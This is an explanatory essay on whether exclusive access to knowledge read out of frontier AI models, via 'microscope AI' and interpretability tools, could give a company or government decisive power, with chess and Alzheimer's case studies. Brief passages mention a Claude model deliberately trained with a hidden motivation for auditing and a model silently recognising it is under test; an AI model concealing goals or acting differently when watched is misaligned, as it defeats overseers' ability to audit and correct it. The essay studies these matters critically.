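# Exclusive possession of knowledge extracted from frontier AI models as a source of power

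## What does it mean to be alone in reading a model's knowledge?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Companies train these models on very large collections of text, code and other data, which enables them to answer questions, write programs and carry out research tasks. A trained model may also contain scientific, strategic or technical knowledge that no person has. A company or government has exclusive possession of such knowledge when it has the knowledge, or the ability to extract it, and no rival does.

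How much power someone gains over everyone else by being the only one who can read a model's knowledge matters to AI safety because of one proposal for handling dangerous models. The proposal is to keep such a model away from the world, study it, and let people use the findings, so if it works, someone will hold those findings.

### How knowledge gets into a model

A language model is a huge set of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. The model converts text into numbers, transforms them layer by layer, and predicts the next word or part of a word. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. The training program compares each prediction with the word that actually came next, adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

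A network that has the fact that Paris is the capital of France somewhere in its weights predicts text better than one that doesn't, so training tends to put it there without anyone typing it in. The same should hold for regularities that no human has noticed, provided they help with prediction. This argument rests on how training works, and it doesn't show which unnoticed regularities a given model has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

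The developer can print out every weight in its model, but it has no index to what the model has learned. Interpretability research tries to supply one by examining the model's internal workings. One approach is to look for a neuron (a single unit of the network) for each concept. Early researchers found some neurons that behave this way, but many others respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

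Much current work therefore looks at activations, the numbers that the network produces between input and output while it processes a particular text. One common hypothesis treats the activations h(x) for an input x as approximately a sum of separate ingredients:

h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a fixed direction in the space of possible activations and stands for one concept, and each α measures how strongly that concept is present in the input. Reading a model would then mean finding the directions and working out which concept each one stands for. Barez and colleagues describe the hypothesis as unproven and cite good evidence that some representations do not fit it.

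They also note that a network may use concepts for which people have no words, and that most research so far has gone into concepts people readily understand. Knowledge that no human has could easily involve the concepts this research has neglected.

AI developers have said openly that they do not understand how their own models work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in April 2025 that outsiders are often surprised and alarmed to learn this. In September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported much the same admission from across the industry.

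### Microscope AI

The best-known plan for using a model's knowledge without using the model is "microscope AI", described in Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). Hubinger, a safety researcher, wrote the post after long exchanges with Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. Hubinger warned that the post was an interpretation of Olah's views, and Olah later called it pretty accurate. The researcher Nick Cammarata coined the name, and Olah credits Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen with much of the thinking behind the idea.

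The plan starts from the complaint that safety researchers worried about agents, meaning AI systems that take actions in the world, yet most had accepted that somebody would have to build them. Olah's alternative is to train a model only to predict some body of data, look inside it to see what it learned, and then act on what one finds. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) reduces this to two steps and adds a safety check to the first. While the model trains, its developers use interpretability tools to verify that it is only predicting, and not searching for ways to bring about some goal. Afterwards, they use the same tools to learn what the model has captured about the data, and use that understanding to guide human decisions.

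Studying a model can teach people about the world because a model that predicts data well must have captured something about whatever produced the data. Olah compares the model to a telescope. An observer who watches how a telescope magnifies the night sky learns something about telescopes, but the remarkable part is what they learn about the stars.

Microscope AI also differs from an oracle, the literature's term for a system that only answers questions. Olah's example is Google Translate. A user types in a sentence and gets a translation, and the value lies in that output. The microscope version would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the program, which a linguist could use to study how the program relates two languages without asking it to translate anything. Microscope AI is the strictest form of what one can call a study-only strategy, in which developers train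 and examine a powerful model but never deploy it to act or to serve the public.

Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to keep up with agents commercially. Hubinger added a qualification that raises the worry about exclusive possession. He wrote that if the interpretability tools are really good and the largest AI coalition has a strong lead over the next largest, the coalition might be able to stick with microscopes for quite some time, perhaps long enough to work out how to make agents safe or to "otherwise get some sort of decisive strategic advantage".

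Hubinger makes this point in two hedged sentences of a post about something else, and does not explain how the advantage would come about. The post also presents it as good news, because a careful leader could stay careful and still come out ahead. The coalition's rivals, and anyone else with no say in what it does, might see it differently. Hubinger's 2020 overview raises the idea again for a model trained purely on science, engineering and mathematics problems, and is a little clearer about how the advantage would arise. Solutions to problems in fields such as protein folding or nanotechnology could bring such large gains that their owner obtains a decisive strategic advantage, which it could then use to make other AI systems safe.

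### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" its usual meaning in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has such an advantage when its technology and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The definition covers only the project's ability, and Bostrom considers separately whether the project would go on to suppress its competitors.

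The bar for world domination is very high, and it changes over time. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may take far more than the power to destroy, since a dominant actor may need to be safe from every existing and future attack. So a company could own a very valuable discovery, or a government a frightening new weapon, and still fall well short of domination.

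Bostrom connects this kind of advantage to knowledge alone. In the book's discussion of oracles, Bostrom writes that even one that works exactly as its builders intended would be "a source of immense power" that could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, and that the operator's power might be illegitimate or might not serve the common good. Although the oracle cannot act, its operator can ask it for step-by-step instructions and follow them. Bostrom concludes that oracles and machines that carry out commands ultimately make the same things possible, but allow different precautions because an oracle is easier to confine.

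Bostrom's argument applies to microscopes only as far as readers can steer their reading towards what they want to know. An oracle's operator chooses the question, but a person looking through a microscope finds whatever the instrument happens to bring into view, which may be the structure of a protein family or many details about punctuation. Bostrom's oracle is also a superintelligence competent in every field, and the book doesn't estimate how many answers, or which ones, would be enough.

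### Three ways to get the knowledge out

Microscope AI relies on reading a model's internals. A developer can also get insights by asking the model questions or having it do research inside the organisation. The method affects who else could have obtained the same insight.

Reading a model's knowledge is the hardest part. Anthropic said in March 2025 that its method at the time captured only a fraction of Claude's computation, even on short, simple prompts, and that understanding the results took hours of human effort. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more convenient tool that uses three copies of a model. The first processes text as usual and produces activations. The second turns an activation into a written explanation, and the third tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions,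 on the theory that an accurate reconstruction means the explanation contained the relevant information.

Anthropic tested the tool on a version of Claude that it had deliberately trained to have a hidden motivation. An auditor with the tool but without the training data identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% without the tool. The tool clearly helped, but the auditor still failed more than four times in five. The tool's explanations can also be plainly false, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes in them and tries to confirm findings by other methods.

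Asking a model takes far less work than reading its internals, and the answer arrives in ordinary language, but it may leave out what the internals contain. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer* (2026) describes a model that had to judge whether conclusions followed logically. It answered yes every time and so was right exactly half the time. A simple classifier reading the activations of one layer would rank a valid conclusion above a sabotaged one about 96 times in 100, even though it had been trained only on other kinds of logical structure.

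The paper attributes only part of the gap in such cases to a known fault, in which a model leans towards one answer label whatever the question. Where this lean is the only problem, an outsider who can see how strongly the model favours each label may be able to correct for it without examining the model's internals. Outsiders may therefore be able to get some of the knowledge that seems available only to the owner of the weights by asking in a better way.

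The remaining route is internal deployment, in which the organisation that built a model uses it without releasing it publicly. The model can write and run code, test ideas and work on a problem for a long time. A resulting discovery may come from this work rather than from knowledge already in the weights. This is no longer a study-only strategy, because the model is acting, though the two could look identical to outsiders.

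Most current evidence about valuable knowledge from frontier models concerns the models' answers and in-house research. Anthropic's reported findings from its new tool are mainly about Claude itself, such as a rhyme it planned in advance or unspoken signs that it had recognised a test. Findings about the outside world are rarer, though *Life Sciences*, a web page from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports one about Alzheimer's disease. So evidence that models produce new knowledge does not yet show that microscope AI works.

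### What one actor can hold alone

"Exclusive" can apply to at least five things here, and an actor may have some of them without the others.

- The weights. Anyone with a copy, and the machines to run it, can question the model without limit and record its activations. A customer who reaches the same model over the internet usually gets only its outputs; Barez and colleagues note that outsiders often have no access to activations.
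- The computing power. Running a large model for weeks takes a lot of it, and so does reading one. Anthropic's tool writes hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) for every activation it explains, which makes it impractical to run over every token of a long transcript.
- The reading tools, meaning the software and trained models that turn activations into something a person can use.
- The expert readers. Older tools produce complex output that only trained researchers can interpret. Olah expected that a complete, faithful account of a network might be as long as the source code of the Linux operating system's core, and somebody would have to understand it.
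- The findings. Once a researcher has written one down, a rival who obtains it can do without the other four, at least for learning what it says. It may fit in an email.

A company can share its method for reading models without giving others access to its own model, as Anthropic did in May 2026. It published the training code for its reading tool, along with finished readers for several open models, whose weights anybody can download. Rival laboratories can therefore use the method on their own models. Anthropic did not publish Claude's weights, however. Building a reader for Claude means running text through Claude, collecting the activations and training two further copies of the model, and an outsider can do none of that without the weights or access that Anthropic grants.

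## What has been learned by looking inside models, and who holds it?

Researchers have mostly found things inside models that people already knew. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many of the ideas human players use inside a chess program that had never seen a human game. It is striking that the program learned these ideas by itself, but extracting them gives nobody an advantage because they are already in chess books. Public examples of new knowledge are much rarer, and the two best documented come from chess and from research on Alzheimer's disease.

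### AlphaZero's chess ideas

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any person. It combines a neural network, which rates positions and suggests moves, with a search that explores how the game might continue. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked, and tried to teach them to top grandmasters.

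To find positions where such ideas might be at work, the researchers took two versions of AlphaZero from its training history and kept the positions in which they preferred different moves. The stronger version was 75 points higher on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which means an expected score of about 61% against the weaker one. Whatever separated them was therefore something AlphaZero had learned late and that helped it win.

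For each position, AlphaZero's search yields a preferred line of play and several worse ones. The researchers assumed that some concept explains the preference, and that the concept corresponds to a direction v in the activations of one layer. They found v by solving this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for all t and j

Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for those at step t of a worse line that branches off at step j. The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present, so the preferred line must score at least as high as the worse ones throughout. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of v's entries, and making it small leaves most entries at zero, which favours one compact idea over a mixture. A vector of all zeros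 also meets the condition as printed, so the actual computation has to exclude it. The problem is convex, so a solution that is the best among those close to it is also the best overall.

Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them, first for teachability. For each vector, they collected other positions that met the same condition. As a student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of those positions. They trained the student to copy the finished program on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Control students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors.

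The researchers then tested the concepts for novelty. They ran 17,184 positions from human games and as many from AlphaZero's own games through the network, and worked out a set of basic directions for each collection. A concept passed if AlphaZero's directions always reproduced it more accurately than the human ones did. This test removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. "Novel" here means foreign to a sample of human games as AlphaZero's network represents them, so some player may still have had the idea.

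Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, name the four grandmasters who took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player solved a set of puzzles, studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage, and nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The published scores are anonymous:

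| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues call the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. If scores change by whole puzzles, with eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain may well be real, but it would then be less than three standard errors from zero, rather than the seven implied by the published figure.

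A bigger weakness is that the study had a control group for the AI students but not for the grandmasters. Nobody knows how much a champion would improve after studying any dozen of AlphaZero's more surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general, and they call the study a proof of concept. At least one player, Kramnik, was already familiar with AlphaZero, because he had co-written the 2022 paper on its chess knowledge.

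The concepts are subtle. In one puzzle, AlphaZero advances a bishop to provoke Black into pushing a pawn, then pulls the bishop back to the square where the grandmaster would have put it. The pushed pawn weakens the cover around Black's king, which allows White to give up the queen a few moves later and still stand better. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Another concept, which involves valuing space over material, was not learned. In the example that Schut and colleagues describe, a player found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson and missed it in another afterwards.

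The method produces no written description of a concept, and the researchers warn that their own descriptions may not capture everything. They used AlphaZero's internals to find each concept and choose positions that illustrate it, but the lesson itself consisted of AlphaZero's moves, which are its outputs. Someone without access to the internals could also have collected surprising moves, but would have had more difficulty working out which ones illustrated the same concept.

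DeepMind had AlphaZero's weights and employed most of the researchers. They published their method and every puzzle they used with the players, but withheld AlphaZero's code and games as proprietary. Readers can study those puzzles but cannot search AlphaZero for more concepts. This restriction matters less than it might, because anyone with enough skill and computing power can try the method on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that is based on the same design and also competes at the highest level.

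### A possible blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

Tom McGrath, a co-author of the chess study, has since moved from DeepMind to Goodfire, where he is chief scientist. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) covers work on Pleiades, a model owned by the company Prima Mente.

Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA data. Each token stands for either one DNA letter or a methyl group, a chemical tag on DNA that helps control which genes are active. The data included DNA fragments that float freely in the blood after cells die. A fragment's length gives clues to how the cell had packed its DNA and how it died.

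Prima Mente then trained another network on Pleiades' internal representations of people's DNA fragments to judge whether each person had Alzheimer's disease. The training data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a diagnosis. The system performed about as well as leading protein-based blood tests, but Prima Mente did not know what the network was relying on, so it brought in Goodfire to find out.

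Goodfire's researchers started with probes, simple classifiers that test whether activations contain a given kind of information. The probes showed that Pleiades represented both methylation and fragment length accurately. But a network can hold information that it never uses, so the researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of it, and all nine closely tracked fragment length. This surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had linked Alzheimer's to methylation and had used fragment length to look for cancer.

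They then tried to use the finding without the model. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, giving 2,478 candidate measurements per person. They repeated the selection on 100 random resamplings of the training data and kept the 11 measurements selected in at least 90. They fed these into a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns a weighted sum into a probability.

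The researchers tested the classifiers on a separate group of 25 people, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had made the diagnosis. They measured how often a classifier ranked a random patient above a random healthy person, where guessing would score 0.5. A classifier using only fragment length scored 0.78, one using only methylation scored 0.55, and one using only estimates of which cells the DNA had come from scored 0.54. A classifier using all three scored 0.84. It scored only 0.51 on data from Parkinson's disease, so it does not seem to detect brain disease in general.

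With 25 people, though, the 95% confidence interval for fragment length runs from 0.56 to 0.95, so the marker could be excellent or barely better than guessing. The interval also overlaps the one for methylation, which runs from 0.29 to 0.79, so it is unclear which of the two is better. Goodfire also cautions that the analysis shows what drives the model's predictions, which could be an artifact of sample collection. Establishing a biological cause would take laboratory experiments.

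Prima Mente had the Pleiades model, and Goodfire had the tools and the people who could use them. Their finding was simply that fragment length is worth examining. Once the companies had published it, any laboratory with suitable blood samples could test it without Pleiades or a sparse autoencoder. If they had kept it secret, outsiders could still have tried fragment length, which cancer researchers already used, but would have had no particular reason to try it first.

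Both companies benefit commercially from a success like this. *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with McGrath and Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, gives Goodfire's valuation as $1.25 billion. Balsam said that Goodfire's deals start at seven figures. He called the Alzheimer's work perhaps the first example of learning something new by studying a model, but stressed that it was a pilot study. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, said that the field has secrets worth tens of millions of dollars that someone could explain in three sentences.

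McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that Goodfire was being "more cagey than is natural or comfortable for me as a scientist". He gave commercial reasons and a safety reason: a company that publishes every step of a line of research cannot back out if the last step turns out to be dangerous. He was talking about new ways to shape what models learn in training, not about Alzheimer's disease. Still, if companies choose what to release, the published discoveries are a poor guide to how many have been made. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with contributors from several AI companies, makes a similar complaint about the whole field, noting that corporations publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest.

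### Why reading is still hard

Sharkey and colleagues think microscope AI already works for some kinds of insight. Besides the chess study, they cite researchers who learned how defendants' faces affect rulings by studying a network trained on mugshots and judges' decisions. Others examined an image network and found previously unknown visual features of immune cells that predict which proteins the cells make. Each of these networks deals with only one subject, so the people studying it knew in advance roughly what its knowledge would be about.

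A wider search is difficult from the first step, which is to divide the network into parts that researchers can study separately. Neurons and layers are poor choices for these parts. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find better ones, but according to Sharkey and colleagues, the method lacks a solid theory of what the right parts would be. Barez and colleagues list practical faults, including duplicate features and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. Two teams using the same method on the same model could therefore produce different lists of what it contains.

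Next, someone has to work out what each part does and check the answer. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, and found that it used Fourier transforms, a mathematical tool for breaking signals into waves. They understood this strategy only in retrospect, even though the network was tiny and the answers to its sums were already known. The answer to an open question in biology isn't known in advance, so the people interpreting a model need to know the subject well enough to recognise that a pattern is new and worth testing. Sharkey and colleagues say that most scientists cannot use microscope AI today because it takes expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the subject itself, and few people have all three.

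Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, doubt that better tools would be enough, because the knowledge may not be there to find. They argue that interpretability interprets "the *model*, not the *world*", and that a model can predict very well without having learned why things happen. In one experiment they cite, models trained on the orbits of planets predicted the paths accurately, but tests of what they had learned found no sign of Newton's laws. Similarly, the internal circuits of models of single cells reflect which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control which. Models of proteins have done better, although the examples Posner and colleagues give, such as the sites where other molecules bind, are concepts that biologists already had.

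Posner and colleagues want to replace these models with their own design, so they have some reason to emphasize the failures. Still, the planetary result is hard to reconcile with Olah's telescope analogy, which assumes that a model that predicts well has captured something worth knowing about the stars. How much this matters depends on what the knowledge is for. A blood test needs only a pattern that reliably accompanies the disease, so fragment length could work even if nobody ever explains the link. A company designing a drug usually wants to know what causes the disease, and a model that has learned only correlations may not contain that information.

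### Reading general-purpose models

General-purpose models might hold strategic or technical knowledge across many fields, and interpreting their internals has become much easier in 2026. Anthropic has a tool that turns the activations of large Claude models into written explanations. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), a second model can recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the original activations from these explanations. Some of the explanations are false, and further training does not make false ones rarer.

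*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) introduces Concept Lens, a tool that can reveal something a model leaves out of its answer. In one test, a model answered that Noor was the youngest both for a consistent puzzle and for one that contradicted itself. In the model's activations, the tool found "youngest person" for the first puzzle and "contradiction between the statements" for the second. When the researchers altered such representations, the model's answers changed as they had predicted, which is good evidence that the model was using them. However, Concept Lens compares activations with candidate phrases, so it can report a concept only if some phrase already describes it.

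The new tools also affect who can interpret a model's activations, because most trained readers work only on the model they were built from. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes models' advantage in explaining their own internals to the way they are built, since a reader made from another model must first learn to translate the activations. That favours whoever owns the weights. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes an attempt to make one fairly small reader work on many different models. This reader learns from stored activations, so the large model does not have to stay in memory during training, but an outsider would still need the owner to supply the activations.

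The expertise needed to interpret models may become less scarce. *Mechanist* (2026) presents an AI system that can draw on 32 basic methods for analysing models. A user states a scientific goal and what would count as success, and the system finds relevant features, runs the experiments and evaluates the results. If systems like this work well, a company could replace a large interpretability team with computing power, and so could any rival with a model worth studying.

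The results reported with these tools concern how models work, or ideas that people can already put into words. Companies have obtained new knowledge, including mathematical proofs, from the answers of general-purpose models, but there seems to be no public case of anyone learning a new fact about the outside world from the internals of Claude, GPT or Gemini. A company could have found such a fact and kept it secret, but the published methods give little reason to think that any company can find them routinely.

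Even with perfect tools for extracting a model's knowledge, people might not be able to understand all of it. Schut and colleagues recruited chess world champions because they suspected that only people at the edge of human knowledge could learn what lay just beyond it, and they discarded every concept that a weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn. A frontier model may have ideas that no expert could learn from a few dozen examples. The model's owner could benefit from such an idea only by letting the model apply it, which is what microscope AI is meant to avoid.

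## How could private knowledge become power, and what else would it take?

Goodfire and Prima Mente's finding about fragment length is not enough by itself to diagnose Alzheimer's disease. Turning it into a medical test would take many more blood samples, a laboratory to process them, a regulator's approval and doctors willing to order the test. Laboratories, factories, money, skilled people and authority are the complementary means that turn knowledge into effects, and someone who has an insight but none of these can do little with it.

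In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly distinguish an AI system's capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. The gap between having an insight and gaining power from it depends on how the insight is used. An owner could try to use it for weapons and cyber operations, for building better AI, for profit or for politics, and each use faces very different obstacles.

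### Weapons, sensors and codes

OpenAI researchers have described the military route to power in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with senior American national security figures. The advances they say could upset the military balance include materials that hide aircraft from radar, better batteries for drones and new ways of detecting submarines.

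Submarines that carry nuclear missiles deter attack because they are hard to find, so an enemy who could find them would weaken their owner's ability to retaliate. Suppose a model contained the recipe for a superconductor that works at higher temperatures than existing superconductors. Superconductors are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance a metal hull causes, and one that needed less cooling would be easier to use at sea. Whoever found the recipe would still have to make the material, build sensors from it, mass-produce them, spread them across an ocean and train people to interpret the signals. Pruet and colleagues say that AI is beginning to show promise in the search for such materials, but that nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

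They also imagine a world in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, and the US Navy would still be waiting for the last of its planned new submarines. This scenario assumes that the whole field speeds up, including experiments, whereas a single insight from a model would speed up only one step of one project.

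Armed forces also take a long time to absorb new technology. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on this process, and compared a force that cannot absorb the technology to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. Rivals may well notice the project in the meantime, because factories, sea trials and large orders of unusual materials are hard to hide.

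Breaking a code could be much quicker. If a model contained a fast method for breaking a common type of encryption, and the method ran on ordinary computers, its owner could start reading messages as soon as a programmer had implemented it. This is plausible, since Google DeepMind's AI agents found two weaknesses in an old form of RSA encryption in 2026. The owner would also need encrypted messages. An intelligence service may have years' worth in storage, collected in the hope of eventually reading them, but an AI company probably doesn't.

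Reading stored messages doesn't alert the victim, but acting on them might, for example if a navy is repeatedly in the right place. A newly discovered flaw in widely used software may let its discoverer into many systems with little more than computers and skilled operators, but this advantage is easier to lose because every intrusion gives the defenders a chance to notice the flaw and repair it.

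Some code-breaking insights need special equipment. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would break widely used codes if run on a large quantum computer, which nobody had built. The mathematics was complete and public, but nobody could use it against real messages for at least the next twenty years.

### Better methods for building AI

A frontier AI company already has almost everything it needs to use a better training method. If the method makes training e times as efficient, a developer with computing power C can train as though it had e × C. A secret method that triples efficiency is therefore far more useful to a company with a hundred thousand chips than to a university with a hundred. A small laboratory that used it would still be behind a rival with ten times its computing power.

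The delay is the time needed to test the method and train a new model, which may be only weeks or months. Customers would see a better product but not what had improved it. If the company used the new model only internally, customers might not see any change.

This route can also strengthen the others, because a better model may contain more insights, including some about how to train its successor. Pruet and colleagues add that models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together. If that continues, the first group to reach an important level of ability in one area will also be the first to do so in many others.

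Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of this kind of runaway progress in AI methods. They note that the number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years while researchers crowd around the same popular ideas, so more research need not bring proportionately more progress. Cost and hardware also limit progress. They accept that AI might one day improve AI methods without bound, but think a gradual increase in automation is more likely. They wrote this in 2025, and the share of AI research done by AI has grown very quickly since.

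Interpretability may be better suited to this route than to any other. Researchers who look inside general-purpose models have so far learned mainly about the models themselves, and the companies that employ these researchers are in the best position to use that knowledge.

### Commercial and financial gain

The quickest way to make money from an insight is probably to trade on it. Someone who can predict a price better than other investors needs capital and access to the market, and could profit within days. But large purchases push the price up, which limits the profit and gives other investors a hint. The advantage in prediction may also be small. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because so much depends on chance. Pruet and colleagues cite studies in which AI roughly matched expert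 forecasters, which doesn't settle whether AI will surpass them.

Selling a new drug takes laboratories, clinical trials, a regulator's approval, a factory and usually many years. Selling it also tends to end the secrecy, because a company that wants a patent must publish its invention in return for a period of exclusive rights. Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos National Laboratory, told Pruet and colleagues that AI may weaken this bargain. An invention can be patented only if it would not have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. If anyone with a good AI tool can invent or reverse-engineer things easily, fewer inventions will qualify, and companies may prefer to keep secrets.

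Fitch also made the boldest claim for the commercial route, that an actor that "goes quiet" to put fusion energy on the grid or develop a $500 electric car "can own the economy of the world". The actor could perhaps keep its design work secret. But a fusion power station needs a site, permits, a construction crew and a grid connection, so its owner would lose the secrecy, though perhaps not the lead, long before it gained that much economic power.

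Most secrets would earn far less. Nathan Labenz spoke of three-sentence secrets worth tens of millions of dollars. Even $100 million is less than a thousandth of the roughly $140 billion that, according to Pruet and colleagues, the US Department of Defense was due to spend on research, development and testing in 2025. A steady supply of such secrets could still pay for the laboratories and factories that other routes to power lack. Money would do less to speed up a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

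### Political strategy

Knowledge can help a government or party predict what opponents will do, plan around it and gain concessions or votes. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI may be able to work out roughly what ministers said in private, without spying or leaks. A government could use this information in a negotiation within hours.

They also describe how better planning could produce a sudden advantage. Some moves are traps: they look attractive for several steps and turn out badly only later. Suppose a player must look k steps ahead to see the harm. If one side can reliably look H₁ steps ahead and the other H₂, the first can set a trap that the second will miss whenever

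H₂ < k ≤ H₁

An improvement in planning may therefore make no difference until H₁ reaches k, when a new option becomes available. Pruet and colleagues take their example from military logistics. In politics, nobody has a full list of the possible moves, and chance events can ruin a plan at any step, so looking further ahead may help less.

This advantage also depends on making new plans whenever circumstances change. A written finding might describe one trap, but an actor that wanted to keep finding new ones would have to keep consulting the model. It would then be using the model as an oracle that answers questions, rather than as a microscope for extracting knowledge.

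A political plan needs people to carry it out, and a group of researchers with a brilliant plan may not have the supporters that a president or a large party has. Even a small group attempting a coup would need soldiers, officials or machines that obeyed it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not help much to persuade people against their own interests, and they criticise the evidence that it might. In one study, some participants only told the researchers whether they believed a claim, and others gave a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway.

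Political advice from a model can take effect within hours in a negotiation or over years in an election campaign. Outsiders would see the resulting political moves but might never learn that a model had suggested them, since following good advice looks much like having good judgement.

### When computers are enough

The worry about exclusive possession is most convincing when an insight can be put to use mainly through computing. The owner of a frontier model already has computers, programmers and money, so it needs little else to use a better training method once it learns one. It also needs little else to use a way to break a cipher, once it has encrypted messages to read. Pruet and colleagues note that advances made inside a small datacentre may be essentially impossible to see from outside, so rivals may have no warning.

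An actor can also gain power without enriching its own economy, by reading a rival's plans or breaking into its computer systems. Slow institutions help the attacker. Pruet and colleagues say organisations would need many years to change their encryption, even if mathematicians quickly found a trustworthy replacement. Victims who do not know that anyone has broken their encryption have no reason to start changing it.

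One actor could gain a large advantage quickly. Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which would be enough for world domination, requires much more, since a nuclear power still has its missiles even if someone else can read its messages. A better training method produces a better model, but putting the new model's insights to use may still require factories and trials. For computing alone to lead to domination, the quick routes to power would have to supply the means for these slower ones, perhaps through a series of better models used to earn money and design factories. That is possible, but nobody has demonstrated it.

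### Spreading a technology through an economy

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's rise depends on how quickly it spreads a general-purpose technology, one with uses in many industries, through its whole economy. According to *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he rejects the theory that countries rise by being first to dominate a few leading industries, such as textiles in the first industrial revolution or chemicals in the second.

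If Ding is right, secrecy hinders this kind of power, because thousands of firms cannot adopt a technology that only one organisation understands. To get the full economic benefit of a general insight, a company or government would have to share it, at least within its own country, which would make it much harder to keep from everyone else.

Putting a new technology to productive use can take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economist Paul David's finding that electricity brought factories little gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines, reorganise the work and train people differently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar path because, although new methods may arrive suddenly, companies have to turn them into products and people have to change how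 they work.

They argue that the real world also slows down learning. AlphaZero could play itself at chess millions of times because losing did no harm. Self-driving cars also learned from their own driving, but this took over two decades because a mistake could kill someone. A tool that the company Epic sold for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. An insight taken from a model could fail in the same way, and fewer people would check it if it were secret.

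Everyone had access to the protein shapes predicted by Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2, so secrecy cannot explain any delay in innovation based on them. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* describes a study in which researchers struggled to detect effects on later innovation after five years. They suggest that five years may be too short, or that predicting protein shapes is only a small part of developing a drug.

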